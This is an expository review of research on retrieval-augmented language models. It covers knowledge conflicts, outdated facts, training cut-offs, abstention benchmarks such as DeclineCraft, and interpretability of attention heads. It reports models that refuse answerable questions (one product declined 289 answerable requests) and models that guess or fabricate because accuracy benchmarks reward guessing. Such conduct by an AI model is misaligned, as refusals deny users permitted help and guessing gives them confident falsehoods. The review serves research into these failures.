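Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) reported in *DYNAMICQA* that models resist correction particularly on facts that change. This would be a serious problem, because people use retrieval largely for such facts. The researchers took questions from PopQA and counted how often editors had changed each fact in Wikidata, a public database. They labelled 2,500 facts with no edits "static" and 2,495 with more than one edit "temporal". They then found a Wikipedia passage containing each answer and made a second version that replaced the answer with a similar but false one.

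A model counted as persuaded if it switched to the passage's answer, and as stubborn if it repeated its earlier answer even though the passage gave a different one.

| Model | Persuaded, static | Persuaded, temporal | Stubborn, static | Stubborn, temporal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 78.4% | 61.0% | 6.2% | 9.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 70.5% | 51.6% | 5.4% | 7.0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 61.5% | 44.8% | 6.9% | 7.5% |

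All three models were persuaded less often on temporal facts. The persuaded share fell by 17 to 19 points, but the stubborn share rose by only 0.6 to 3.2. Most of the drop therefore went to replies that matched neither the passage nor the earlier answer, and such replies are weak evidence of override.

The researchers also measured how far a passage shifted the whole range of a model's answers. They drew ten answers without the passage and ten with it, and grouped each set by meaning. If *p* is the probability distribution of a group without the passage and *q* that of a group with it, the coherent persuasion score is

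CP = the average of KL(*p*, *q*) over all pairs of groups,

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. For Llama 2 on the temporal facts, this score had a correlation of −0.27 with the number of edits and 0.10 with the subject's fame. Edits were the better predictor, although a correlation of −0.27 accounts for only about 7% of the variation.

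Augenstein, one of the researchers, summarised this work in a keynote paper, *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2025). She concludes that retrieved text easily replaces facts that never change but is less likely to update facts that change regularly. However, she also reports that in later work with real retrieved documents, her group found that conflicts with memory were rare and that artificial tests exaggerated their effect. In those tests, which asked models to verify claims, models also made more use of evidence published after the claim.

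A competing benchmark, MuLan, had found that changeable facts were easier to update. Dey, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs*, repeated both studies, confirmed both results, and then applied each study's method to the other's data. Using MuLan's method, Llama 2 Chat adopted an altered fact as follows:

| Data | Fixed facts | Changeable facts |
|---|---|---|
| MuLan | 38.7% | 52.4% |
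| DynamicQA | 44.3% | 26.6% |

The direction of the result depended on the data, even with the same model and method. MuLan classifies facts by type and counts anything with one valid answer at a time as changeable. DynamicQA relies on edit counts, but 1,369 of its 2,495 temporal facts had only two edits, which could be corrections or changes of wording. Its questions include who directed a film, which doesn't change. MuLan also told the model to "imagine" that the altered fact was true, which differs from giving it a retrieved page. In two of three Gemma 3 models, the results for changeable and fixed facts were almost equal. Dey and colleagues consider it an open question whether context reliably resolves temporal conflicts.

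The results of Jeripity Venkata's 2026 study of PopQA differ from DynamicQA's in another way. In a regression on both fame and number of edits, fame predicted resistance to the document (the coefficient for following the document was −0.92), but the number of edits did not (+0.02). Jeripity Venkata suggests that edits to PopQA's mostly stable facts reflect editors' activity, whereas DynamicQA includes facts that change, such as who is prime minister.

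That explanation is incomplete, because DynamicQA took its temporal facts from PopQA too. The difference in how the studies counted edits probably matters more. Marjanović and colleagues counted edits to a single fact, with a maximum of 23. Jeripity Venkata counted edits to the subject's entire entry, which averaged about 70, and editors can revise a film's entry 70 times without changing the listed director. The models were also developed two years apart. Neither study used a set of facts known to have changed, such as officeholders, so neither settles whether real change makes a fact harder to correct.

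### Where a model's knowledge ends

A model's memory can be out of date on anything that changed after its knowledge ends, which is often not the cut-off date its developer states. *Dated Data* (2024) estimated models' effective cut-offs for individual sources, such as Wikipedia, by checking which month's version of the text each model predicted best. For many models, especially newer ones, the estimate was far from the reported date. *Dated Data* traces the mismatch to problems in removing duplicates from training data and to old text in new crawls of the web.

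A second method uses verb tense. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) gave models the words "In 1960 there", varied the year, and looked for the first year at which "is" or "will" became more probable than "was". Across 13 models without post-training, this year was on average ten months from the end of the training data. The *Dated Data* method was off by 2.7 years on average. For Llama 3.1 8B, whose data end in December 2023, the *Dated Data* method gave May 2019, while the tense method (with months added to the prompt) gave April 2023.

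The two methods may measure different things, although Van Adrichem and colleagues treat such gaps as errors in the older method. A model's training data could contain mostly 2019 versions of Wikipedia articles but also news from 2023. Its answers on topics learned from Wikipedia would then be four years out of date.

*LLMLagBench* (2025) compared the date stated by the developer, the date given by the model itself and the dates at which the benchmark detected a change in the model's knowledge:

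| Model | Developer | Model itself | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | August 2023 | 2021 | April 2023 and August 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023 and December 2024 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | Not stated | October 2023 | February 2023 and May 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | Not stated | September 2023 | July 2024 |

Two measured dates suggest that a model's knowledge becomes sparser before it ends. All four models gave a cut-off earlier than their last measured date, so asking a model for its cut-off is a poor way to determine it.

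The gap also depends on the topic. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) tested knowledge of dated financial facts and found that Llama-3.3-70B's knowledge ended ten quarters before its stated cut-off. *FinCutBench* (2026) describes earlier work on how knowledge of a company's accounts relates to the company's size and market attention. A designer who retrieves documents only for events after the stated cut-off would therefore leave the model to answer from memory about some years it barely knows.

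A model can favour an old fact over a newer one even when the change happened before its training cut-off. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models on 8,746 changes of officeholder, such as heads of government, chief executives and football coaches. When the question asked who holds the post without giving a date, the models rated the previous holder as more probable in 53–54% of cases. In some of these cases the model knew the successor. Among the changes where a model could produce the new name when the question included a date, it preferred the old name without a date and the new name with one in 4–10%. Putting "As of" and a date in front of the question recovered the new name in 61–81% of those cases. The researchers had selected these cases because they respond to dates, so the last figure is weak evidence about outdated answers in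 general.

### Today's date and the date on a document

Answering a question about the "latest" or "current" version of something requires knowing today's date. After post-training, the models that van Adrichem and colleagues studied placed the current year within a year of the end of their training data. A model in use for two years would get the year wrong by default, so many systems put today's date in the prompt.

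Telling a model the current year corrects the year it states more reliably than how it treats other dates. The researchers told models that the current year was one of 351 years between 1900 and 2250, then asked for the year and checked the choice of verb tense. Qwen3.5-9B stated the right year every time, but its tenses matched that year only 1.1% of the time. The larger Qwen3.5-27B also stated every year correctly and matched the tense 53.3% of the time. Most of the target years were far from the present, so the test was much harder than correcting the date by a year or two. The models also did not answer from documents, so the effect on retrieval is uncertain.

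Ahmed and colleagues gave the model the old document for 50 of their reversals and varied only whether the question's date fell before or after the change. The model should give the old answer for the earlier date and the new answer for the later one. With dates alone, four models changed their answers only modestly. When the prompt also specified when the old advice stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched correctly in all 50 cases. Llama-3.1-70B did so in 47 cases with that information in a sentence and in all 50 with it in a table. The smaller models improved less.

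The weak result with dates alone is partly reasonable, because a medical guideline from 2019 may still be in force in 2026, and its date doesn't show whether anyone has withdrawn it. The HoH result is harder to excuse, because the prompt included the newer passage and explained how to choose. FreshQA also found little benefit from dates. Adding each search result's date, source and other details to its text raised GPT-4's score by less than one point.

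### A separate failure, or familiar ones with dates

Many cases of temporal confusion are also cases of parametric override or, as with "14 to 21 days", conflation. The experiments give little reason to think that a fact's age changes how these errors arise. HoH compares outdated passages with irrelevant ones but not with false ones, so it can't show whether outdated facts mislead a model more than claims that were never true.

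Two cases remain. When a model picks the old page over the new one, its whole answer comes from one retrieved chunk, so it has neither overridden the context from memory nor joined details. When a model misjudges today's date, there may be no conflict. The page with separate limits for 2025 and 2026 is correct, and the model may know nothing else about the shop. It reads both limits correctly but applies the wrong one. Ahmed and colleagues argue on similar grounds that the problem differs from an ordinary conflict between memory and context. In their view, the key question is whether a model stops relying on a document once it no longer applies.

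The label also helps in checking answers, because both facts were once true. An outdated return limit still matches last year's version of the shop's page, unlike an invented one, which matches no version. In the Indian insurance example, a checker that looks for support anywhere in the retrieved documents would accept the old 49% limit, since the 2015 circular supports it. A reliable checker has to test whether the source was valid on the date in question.

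The reference answers need dates for the same reason. FreshQA gives each question a date for its next review, because an answer key can become outdated. HoH keeps every earlier answer alongside the current one. A grader with only the current answer would mark "21 days" wrong but couldn't tell whether it was last year's rule or a number the model had made up.

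## Absence hallucination in experiments where there is nothing to find

Experimenters produce absence hallucination by asking about something that the document collection doesn't cover. The search returns pages on other topics, and a faithful model declines to answer. However, a model that learned the missing fact in training can answer correctly without support from the documents. A test must therefore use facts that no model could have learned, or include a rule for scoring correct answers from memory.

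### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace guessing to the way developers score models. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs *k* points and an abstention earns 0. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, giving it earns on average

*p* − *k*(1 − *p*).

This beats the 0 points for abstaining only when

*p* > *k* / (*k* + 1).

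If a wrong answer loses 4 points, answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above 80%. The threshold is 50% for a 1-point penalty and 90% for a 9-point penalty. With no penalty, the threshold is zero, so any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

Suppose the search misses the kettle page and the chatbot's best guess, 30 days, has a 40% chance of being right. If a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and deducts nothing for an error, this guess earns 0.4 points on average. If the test deducts 4 points for an error, the same guess loses 2 points on average.

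Most tests count only correct answers. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so they tend to select for guessing. Retrieval doesn't remove this incentive, because a guess still scores better than saying "I don't know" whenever the search fails.

The journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), demonstrates the incentive to guess. The researchers had a model answer each of 4,326 short factual questions twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. For Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from 28% to 9% but also cut correct ones from 71% to 61%. An accuracy leaderboard would therefore rank the safer system lower. If correct answers earned one point and wrong answers lost one, abstaining would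 raise the average score from 0.43 to 0.52.

A separate part of the theory explains why a model has a plausible wrong answer to give. Any language model can be used to classify statements as true or false, by treating those it assigns a high enough probability as true. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model's rate of false output is at least about twice the error rate of this classifier, less some correction terms. No pattern separates a stranger's real birthday from the other 364 dates, so the classifier does badly on birthdays and the model invents them. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data occur only once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. This result covers models that haven't been post-trained and whose probabilities match the frequencies in their training data. False answers aren't inevitable, since a model can abstain when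 it is uncertain, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out.

The scoring argument explains a general bias towards answering, but it doesn't predict how a given model will behave. A model that had fully adapted to accuracy scoring would never abstain, yet real models do. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) estimates that Gemma 27B, given no threshold, abstains half the time when its confidence is 38.6%. That would be the right threshold if the penalty for an error were about 0.6 points.

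Telling a model the penalty doesn't make it follow the rule either. When Kalai and colleagues stated the scoring in the prompt, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 abstained more as the penalty rose, but still answered too often. With a penalty of 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero, worse than if they had never answered.

The threshold also considers only how likely an answer is to be true, ignoring whether the documents support it. If a model is 99% sure of a fact from memory, the rule favors answering even with a penalty of 9 for a wrong answer, and even if the documents don't mention the fact. A model could therefore follow the rule perfectly and still produce absence hallucinations, most of which would be true.

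### Questions about things added later

The Retrieval-Augmented Generation Benchmark (RGB) of 2024 introduced negative rejection, a test of whether a system declines to answer when the retrieved documents lack the answer. *MARO* (Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues, 2026) places it at the start of this line of work. UAEval4RAG followed in 2025 with six categories of unanswerable request. One, "out-of-database", includes questions about news more recent than anything in the collection. UAEval4RAG scores answerable and unanswerable requests together, because a system that refuses everything would otherwise look perfect.

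Both tests judge a system's answers against its documents. For *DECLINECRAFT*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) wanted questions that a model could not answer from either the documents or its memory. They used the video game Minecraft because its developers keep adding to it. The collection contains 2,642 pages from the game's wiki as they stood on 31 March 2025. The unanswerable questions come from 170 pages that editors created after that date.

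For each question, a language model invents a short scenario for a player from three random passages in the old pages. A program then finds a passage related to the scenario, which comes from the old pages if the question should be answerable and from the new pages if it should not. The language model writes a question about a fact in that passage. Another model checks that the old pages contain the answers to the answerable questions but not to the unanswerable ones. The researchers read all the unanswerable questions and replaced 21 malformed ones, such as a question about a creeper (a monster that explodes) with a diamond sword. The final set has 700 answerable and 300 unanswerable questions.

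One unanswerable question describes a player jumping a fence on horseback and asks how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The answer is 4, but the item's page dates from July 2025. The search returns pages on leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor, and models replied in three ways:

- Gemma 4 31B abstained. It replied that the context had no answer and listed only the other four materials.
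- Qwen3 32B, in thinking mode, replied that copper horse armor was "not a recognized item in the game" and would provide 0 points. It then offered the value for golden horse armor, 7. This is premise denial.
- Llama 3.3 70B, without retrieval, made up a value of 8. With retrieval, it abstained.

Only the first reply counts as a correct abstention. The retrieved pages make the case resemble context interpolation, but it seems to be absence hallucination, because an honest assistant would say that it found nothing about copper horse armor.

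Thakur and colleagues ran 27 models, 13 of them both with and without thinking, which gives 40 configurations. Each answered without retrieval, with five passages from a single search, and with up to two further rounds of searching if the model judged its passages insufficient. These are the averages:

| | No retrieval | One search | Up to three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable: correct abstention | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |
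| Unanswerable: premise denial | 32.4% | 13.8% | 17.5% |
| Unanswerable: attempted answer | 50.5% | 29.8% | 36.1% |
| Answerable: attempted | 90.6% | 97.3% | 97.9% |
| Answerable: accuracy | 24.3% | 68.5% | 69.3% |

One search raised correct abstention significantly in 38 of the 40 configurations and lowered it in none. The models also attempted more of the answerable questions, so they hadn't become more cautious in general. For example, a model with pages on four other kinds of horse armor in its context has some evidence that its sources don't cover copper horse armor.

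The prompts may account for part of the gain. Without retrieval, the prompt instructed the model to refuse if its own knowledge lacked the answer. With retrieval, it instructed the model to refuse if "the provided context or your own knowledge" lacked it. Read literally, the second instruction requires a refusal whenever the context lacks the answer, even if the model could answer from its own knowledge.

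After one search, models varied widely in how often they correctly abstained. Gemma 4 31B without thinking abstained on 83.3% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 95.7% of the answerable ones. Qwen3-Next abstained correctly on only 13.0%. Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking had the highest rate of correct abstention, 87.7%, but attempted only 78.7% of the answerable questions. For example, it declined to name the mob (creature) that scares off cave spiders, although the top passage named armadillos. Gemma's result needs some caution, because the same model had checked the questions and a smaller Gemma labelled the replies. The smaller model agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 96% of a sample of 70 replies.

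Neither model size nor release date was significantly associated with correct abstention (rank correlations of −0.24 over 20 open models and −0.16 over all 27). Larger models did answer the answerable questions more accurately (correlation of 0.60). The closed models in the test were all smaller versions, such as GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, so the result may not apply to the strongest systems of late 2026.

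To check whether any model had learned the new pages in training, the researchers scored the models' answers without retrieval. GPT-OSS 120B did best, with 19.8%, although its knowledge ends in June 2024. It must have guessed from older rules of the game, for example by assuming that a new copper tool accepts the same enchantment as an iron one. Since no other model did better, the test provides no evidence that any had seen the new pages.

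### Denying that the thing exists

Qwen's answer that copper horse armor doesn't exist would have been true in March 2025. Thakur and colleagues still count it as a failure because old pages and old training data can't show what the game contains when the user asks. A player who has just found the armor will ignore the denial, but software acting on the answer may treat the horse as unprotected.

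An objection is that the prompt never mentioned that the game might have changed. It introduced the model as an expert on the Minecraft wiki, and an expert who knows four kinds of horse armor might reasonably say that there isn't a fifth. Thakur and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether a warning about newer items would reduce denials. They did repeat their analysis with a lenient rule that accepts a denial as a correct abstention, and some of the findings changed:

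| Finding | Strict rule | Lenient rule |
|---|---|---|
| One search raises the rate | 38 of 40 configurations | 32 of 40 |
| Further rounds lower it | 30 of 40 | 22 of 40 |
| Thinking without retrieval | Lowers it in 8 of 13 models, raises it in none | Lowers it in 3, raises it in 5 |
| Correlation with release date | None significant | 0.47, newer models higher |

The effects of searching hold under both rules. The effect of thinking depends on how denials are scored, because thinking mostly changed how models declined. Without retrieval, thinking lowered correct abstention by 14 points on average. It turned 372 abstentions into denials and only 51 denials into abstentions. After one search, thinking had mixed effects even under the strict rule. It raised correct abstention by an average of 11.6 points in the six Qwen3 models and lowered it by the same amount in the other seven.

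The choice of rule also changes how models compare. Command A abstained correctly on 69.7% of the unanswerable questions after one search, and the Qwen3.5 models on 35.1%. Under the lenient rule, the rates are 72.0% and 73.9%. Someone who only wants to avoid made-up values would see little difference between them, but a user who asks about a recent product would get the answer that it doesn't exist much more often from Qwen3.5.

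### When the system searches again

Further rounds of searching lowered correct abstention by 10 points on average and raised accuracy on the answerable questions by less than one point. One question was about the archetypes (variants) of the Sulfur Cube, a creature that the developers added after the cut-off. GPT-OSS 120B made up three types without retrieval and abstained after one search. After more searching, it found the page on Magma Cubes, answered that a Magma Cube is "sometimes called a 'Sulfur Cube'" and described that creature's three sizes.

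Longer contexts may explain part of the drop. In 11 models that the researchers also tested with ten passages from a single search, the rate of correct abstention fell from 56.8% with five passages to 51.7% with ten, and to 44.9% with repeated searching. The researchers couldn't separate the effects of the extra passages, the new queries and the step in which the model judges its own context.

Other improvements to the search had a similar, weaker effect. Rewriting the query and reranking the results lowered average correct abstention from 54.7% to 49.8%. The rate fell for all 12 models tested, though few of the individual drops were significant. Plain keyword search gave the highest abstention, 59.4%, but lower accuracy on answerable questions. A search that finds more closely related pages seems to make a missing answer harder to notice.

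Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, studied models that decide when to search, up to ten times per question. They used 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable because they concern something unknown (who won the 2030 World Cup), rest on a false premise (how many eggs tigers lay) or leave out something essential (the capital of Georgia, which could be the country or the US state). Across nine models, search raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. The paper reports that search also reduced abstention on the unanswerable questions by 12.8% in relative terms.

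More than half of that reduction comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose abstention rate fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight lost about 2.5 points on average, and Kimi-K2 gained half a point. Having a search tool therefore did little harm to most models, but the harm grew with more searching. As the researchers raised o4-mini's search limit from 0 to 19, its accuracy levelled off after about seven searches, while its abstention rate kept falling.

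DeclineCraft found a large gain in abstention from the first search, while this study found a small loss. Much of the difference probably comes from the kind of question asked. A careful reader can tell from the wording alone that nobody knows who won the 2030 World Cup, so a model needs no documents to abstain, and a search can only distract it. The wording of the copper armor question gives no such clue. The studies also treat denial differently. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues accept "tigers don't lay eggs" as a reply because it correctly identifies the false premise. DeclineCraft penalises denials, even true ones, because the model can't verify them.

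The retrieved documents also affect whether a model abstains. For each unanswerable question, a language model sorted the documents into those that appeared to support an answer and those that indicated there was none. Models abstained 16–20% of the time with only the first kind and 89–99% of the time with only the second. The documents may not cause all of this difference, because questions that are famous for having no answer also attract documents of the second kind. These documents made up only 13–22% of the search results, since people mostly write about what they know. When the researchers added ten artificial ones for every question, average abstention rose only from 50.2% to 53.8%, perhaps because the search ranked them too low.

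Earlier turns in a conversation also affected how often GPT-4o-mini abstained on a final unanswerable question. It abstained less often if all the previous questions had been answerable, and about as often as before if none had been.

### Three products and eighteen missing answers

Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, tested three commercial products, including one sold by their employer, CustomGPT.ai. They took 1,000 short factual questions, collected one web page for each and uploaded the same pages to every product. They found that 18 of the pages didn't contain the answer, and kept those 18 questions as "canaries", which a system that relies on its documents should decline to answer. They asked every question three times, so each product had 54 canary trials.

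| Product and model | Abstained, all questions | Correct when answering | Canary trials answered | Canary answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.4 | 3.3% | 98.0% | 22.2% (12) | 6 |
| Gemini, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 97.0% | 98.1% (53) | 33 |
| CustomGPT.ai, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.1% | 97.5% | 16.7% (9) | 6 |

The products were about equally accurate when they answered, but they differed greatly on the canaries. OpenAI answered about four of the 18 and CustomGPT.ai about three. That is too few questions to tell the two apart, and repeating a question adds little independent evidence. The gap between these two and Gemini is much too large to be due to chance.

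The systems did not all get the same prompt. The researchers told OpenAI and Gemini to rely on the documents and gave them a sentence to use when declining. CustomGPT.ai's product doesn't accept such an instruction with each question, and the researchers discovered afterwards that it had never received the sentence. This probably put their own product at a disadvantage, though it still declined most often. The missing sentence can't explain the difference between OpenAI and Gemini, which had the same instruction.

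CustomGPT.ai's low hallucination rate on the canaries came with many unnecessary refusals. It declined 289 times, about one in ten, when the answer was in the collection. In 258 of those cases it returned no citations, which the researchers interpret to mean that its search found nothing and it then declined by policy. Gemini's search attached passages to almost every request, and the model nearly always answered.

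This is some evidence of how a product behaves when its search finds nothing, but the refusals may themselves explain the missing citations, because a reply that declines to answer has nothing to cite. A developer could test this by making the search tool return an empty list, then repeating the question with irrelevant pages. The same test would suit an agent, a model that calls search and other tools on its own, because a tool can return an empty list or an error at any step.

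### When a correct answer counts as a failure

At least half of each product's canary answers were correct, but Do Rosario and colleagues penalize them 4 points, the same as wrong ones. They argue that the customer bought a system that answers from the customer's documents, and that a correct answer from memory shows the system doesn't do this. They expect the same system to make something up when asked about a contract or a medical record, which it can't answer correctly from memory. Readers who assume that an answer comes from the documents also can't tell when it doesn't.

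One argument against the penalty is that the questions were about public facts. People who ask such questions generally want the truth, so a correct answer serves them better than a refusal. The penalty also treats a correct answer and a fabricated one as equally harmful, which few users would accept. DeclineCraft is more permissive, allowing answers from memory and testing only what memory can't contain.

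The prediction about private documents is also untested, as the researchers acknowledge. A model might answer freely when it recognises a public fact and abstain when it doesn't. DeclineCraft offers a partial check, because it included Gemini 3 Flash, the model behind the Gemini product. After one search, the model correctly abstained on 71.3% of questions whose answers it couldn't have known. The prompts, search systems and thinking settings differed, but the result suggests that answering 98.1% of canaries doesn't mean fabricating at that rate on unfamiliar material. However, 20 of Gemini's 53 canary answers were wrong, which put its accuracy at 62%, well below the 80% above which answering scores better than abstaining when the penalty is 4.

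The rule for scoring correct canary answers can change the ranking. With a penalty of 9, Gemini scores 0.588 and CustomGPT.ai 0.645. If correct canary answers earned a point like other correct answers, Gemini would score about 0.70 and CustomGPT.ai about 0.67, which would put Gemini ahead. OpenAI comes first under either rule.

A reply can also admit that the documents lack the answer and then offer something anyway. Khoeurn and colleagues call this a hedge and count it separately from refusals and answers. In their test on 245 Korean policy reports, their own system of five language-model agents often hedged on the ten questions that the reports couldn't answer. An ordinary retrieval system refused those questions but also refused about a fifth of the answerable ones. DeclineCraft, like PFaithBench, would count a reply such as "I can't find anything on kettles, but many shops allow 30 days"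 as an attempted answer.

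## Measurements inside the model

Researchers who have a model's weights can record the calculations between its input and its answer, and can alter them to see whether the answer changes. This helps to distinguish errors that look the same in the output. If a chatbot answers "30 days" when a page in its context gives 21 days, it may have missed the number on the page, or it may have picked it up but given more weight to a number learned in training.

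### Attention heads and feed-forward layers

A language model turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (24 in Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, and 64 in Qwen3-32B). Each layer adds something to every vector. After the last layer, the model uses the last token's vector to calculate the probability of each possible next token.

Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and each layer has several. For the token at position *i*, a head gives each token *j* up to that point a weight *a*ᵢⱼ and adds

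Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ *x*ⱼ *W*

to the vector. Here *x*ⱼ is the vector of token *j*, and *W* is a matrix, learned in training, that determines what the head passes on. Some heads mainly make the tokens they attend to more likely as output, and researchers call these copying heads. When the model is about to write the return limit, a copying head can give a high weight to "21" on the kettle page and so make "21" more likely.

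A feed-forward layer works on one token's vector at a time. It compares the vector *x* with thousands of patterns *k*ₙ and adds

Σₙ *f*(*x·k*ₙ) *v*ₙ,

where *v*ₙ is the vector paired with each pattern and *f* turns the closeness of the match into a coefficient. The patterns and their paired vectors come from training, so these layers can store facts. For example, a pattern that matches "capital of Poland" may have a paired vector that makes "Warsaw" more likely.

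These two components suggest a two-route account of parametric override. Copying heads bring in the document's answer, feed-forward layers add the remembered one, and override occurs when the second contribution outweighs the first. Researchers test such accounts with a few standard techniques:

- The logit lens applies the model's final step to a vector from an earlier layer, which gives the token the model would predict if it stopped there.
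- A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property from the vectors. If it succeeds, the information is present, but the model may not use it.
- An intervention changes a component's output during a run, by setting it to zero (knocking it out), multiplying it or replacing it with the output from another prompt. If the answer changes, the component can influence it.

### Memory heads and context heads

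The first studies of this conflict looked for individual attention heads that favoured either the context or the model's memory. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, told models that the capital of Poland was London, then asked for the capital. In Pythia-1.4B, they measured how far each of the 384 heads favoured "Warsaw" over "London". They then multiplied the output of one head in layer 15 that favoured memory by −0.7, which reverses its effect. The share of answers that matched the context rose from 26% to 86.2%, and the share from memory fell from 43% to 4%.

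Reversing a head changes the model more than removing it does, so this result shows how much influence the head can have but not how much override it normally causes. The head was also specialized, promoting largely geographical words. On CounterFact, which covers a broader set of facts, the same intervention reduced both kinds of answers and increased those that matched neither source.

In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024), Jin, Cao and colleagues traced how two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, arrive at an answer. The last token first received information about the question. Attention heads in later layers then brought in an answer. Memory heads supplied the capital the model remembered, and context heads supplied the one stated in the context. Across eight models, removing the heads that worked against memory raised the average share of remembered answers from 49.7% to 93.7%,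 and removing those that worked against the context raised the average share of context answers from 50.3% to 88.8%.

When the context contained both the true capital and a false one, GPT-2 XL gave the true one 97.6% of the time. It copied that answer from the supporting statement and no longer retrieved it from memory. This may help explain why models in Xie and colleagues' experiments gave the remembered answer more often when a passage supported it. Judging by the output alone, such an answer looks like override, although the model took it from the context.

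The timing seems to be general. When Fouilhé and colleagues applied the logit lens to their capital-city prompts, the remembered and stated answers separated clearly only in the second half of the network in every model family they tested.

The roles of attention heads and feed-forward layers are less distinct than the two-route account suggests. Jin and colleagues found that disabling early feed-forward layers strongly affected the answer, while disabling late ones had little effect. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes an attention head in GPT-2 that can map countries to capitals by itself, so attention heads also hold some facts.

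### ReDeEP: two scores for one answer

In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) moved from single capitals to full answers written from retrieved documents. They ran Llama-2-7B-chat on RAGTruth, the collection of hand-labelled answers, and calculated two scores for each token of an answer.

The external context score, *E*, is meant to measure how well a head's use of the context carries through to the output. It is the cosine similarity between the final-layer vector of the token being scored and the average final-layer vector of the 10% of context tokens to which the head gives the most weight.

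The parametric knowledge score, *P*, is meant to measure how much a feed-forward layer adds from memory. It compares the predicted probabilities that the logit lens gives just before and just after the layer, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions.

In 1,006 of the model's 1,024 heads, *E* was higher on average for faithful answers than for unfaithful ones. In the late feed-forward layers, *P* was higher for unfaithful answers. According to GPT-4o, the passage that received the most attention exposed the error in 77.5% of the unfaithful cases. Sun and colleagues concluded that the model usually finds the right information but loses it later in the calculation.

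To test for cause, the researchers replaced the attention weights of 32 copying heads with random ones and, separately, multiplied the output of five late feed-forward layers by ten. Both changes affected the probability of faithful answers more than the same changes to neighbouring components did. Jin and colleagues found that removing late feed-forward layers had little effect. The two results can both be true, because a component that contributes little at its normal strength can still distort an answer at ten times that.

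The detector combines the two scores as

*H* = Σ *αP* − Σ *βE*,

where the sums run over the late feed-forward layers and copying heads most closely linked to unfaithful answers, and *α* and *β* are positive weights fitted to labelled data. A high *H* means much input from feed-forward layers and little resemblance to the context. One version averages *H* over tokens, and another compares whole chunks. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (50 is guessing). Dolly is a second set of answers from accurate documents.

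| Data and model | ReDeEP, by token | ReDeEP, by chunk | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, Llama 2 7B | 73.3 | 74.6 | 72.9 |
| RAGTruth, Llama 2 13B | 81.8 | 82.4 | 80.9 |
| RAGTruth, Llama 3 8B | 75.2 | 72.9 | 70.9 |
| Dolly, Llama 2 7B | 68.8 | 79.5 | 71.1 |
| Dolly, Llama 2 13B | 72.3 | 84.2 | 72.1 |
| Dolly, Llama 3 8B | 67.0 | 73.5 | 70.4 |

The better version of ReDeEP always came first, but on RAGTruth it led by less than two points for both Llama 2 models. At this level it can rank answers for a person to check, but it would make many mistakes if it approved or rejected them alone. Later probes have done better on RAGTruth. *SIRIN* (2026), a toolkit for such detectors, reports 88.0 for its best probe on the question-answering part. But access to a model's internal states is not always an advantage. On another set of questions, SIRIN's best probe scored 78.4, while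 a small language model trained to judge the text scored 87.0.

The two scores are also less precise than their names suggest, and the researchers call them proxies. A faithful answer resembles its source however the model produced it, so a high *E* doesn't prove that a particular head copied anything. The chunk version of *E* is close to an ordinary text comparison, because it uses a separate embedding model to compare the answer with the passages that received the most attention. *P* measures any change a feed-forward layer makes to the prediction, including changes unrelated to remembered facts.

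### When heads change role

If a head always favoured memory, switching it off would be a simple way to make a model follow its documents. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, tested this idea with ParaConflict, a collection of facts about capitals, athletes, authors, languages and companies. Each fact comes with a false statement in a single sentence and with a fluent paragraph that supports the same falsehood. In a small Gemma model, they picked the four heads whose removal most raised the probability of the false answer when the prompt contained only the sentence. They then removed the same heads with the paragraph in the prompt:

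| Head removed (layer, head) | Change with false sentence | Change with false paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| 15, 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| 9, 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| 13, 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

Two of the four heads reversed their effect, though the claim in the context was the same. A head's contribution depends on the vectors it receives from earlier layers, and a paragraph changes those vectors.

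Interventions also interfered with one another. With the false paragraph in the prompt, the model gave the remembered answer a probability of 0.03. The single best intervention raised this to 0.12 and the best three together raised it to 0.24, but the best ten together raised it only to 0.14.

These results are stronger evidence against fixed labels such as "memory head" than against the idea of two competing sources. Li and colleagues also found some heads that had a consistent effect across every kind of prompt they tried. They recorded those heads' outputs in a first run and added scaled copies in a second, which let them steer the model towards either source, even when that meant overriding a fluent paragraph.

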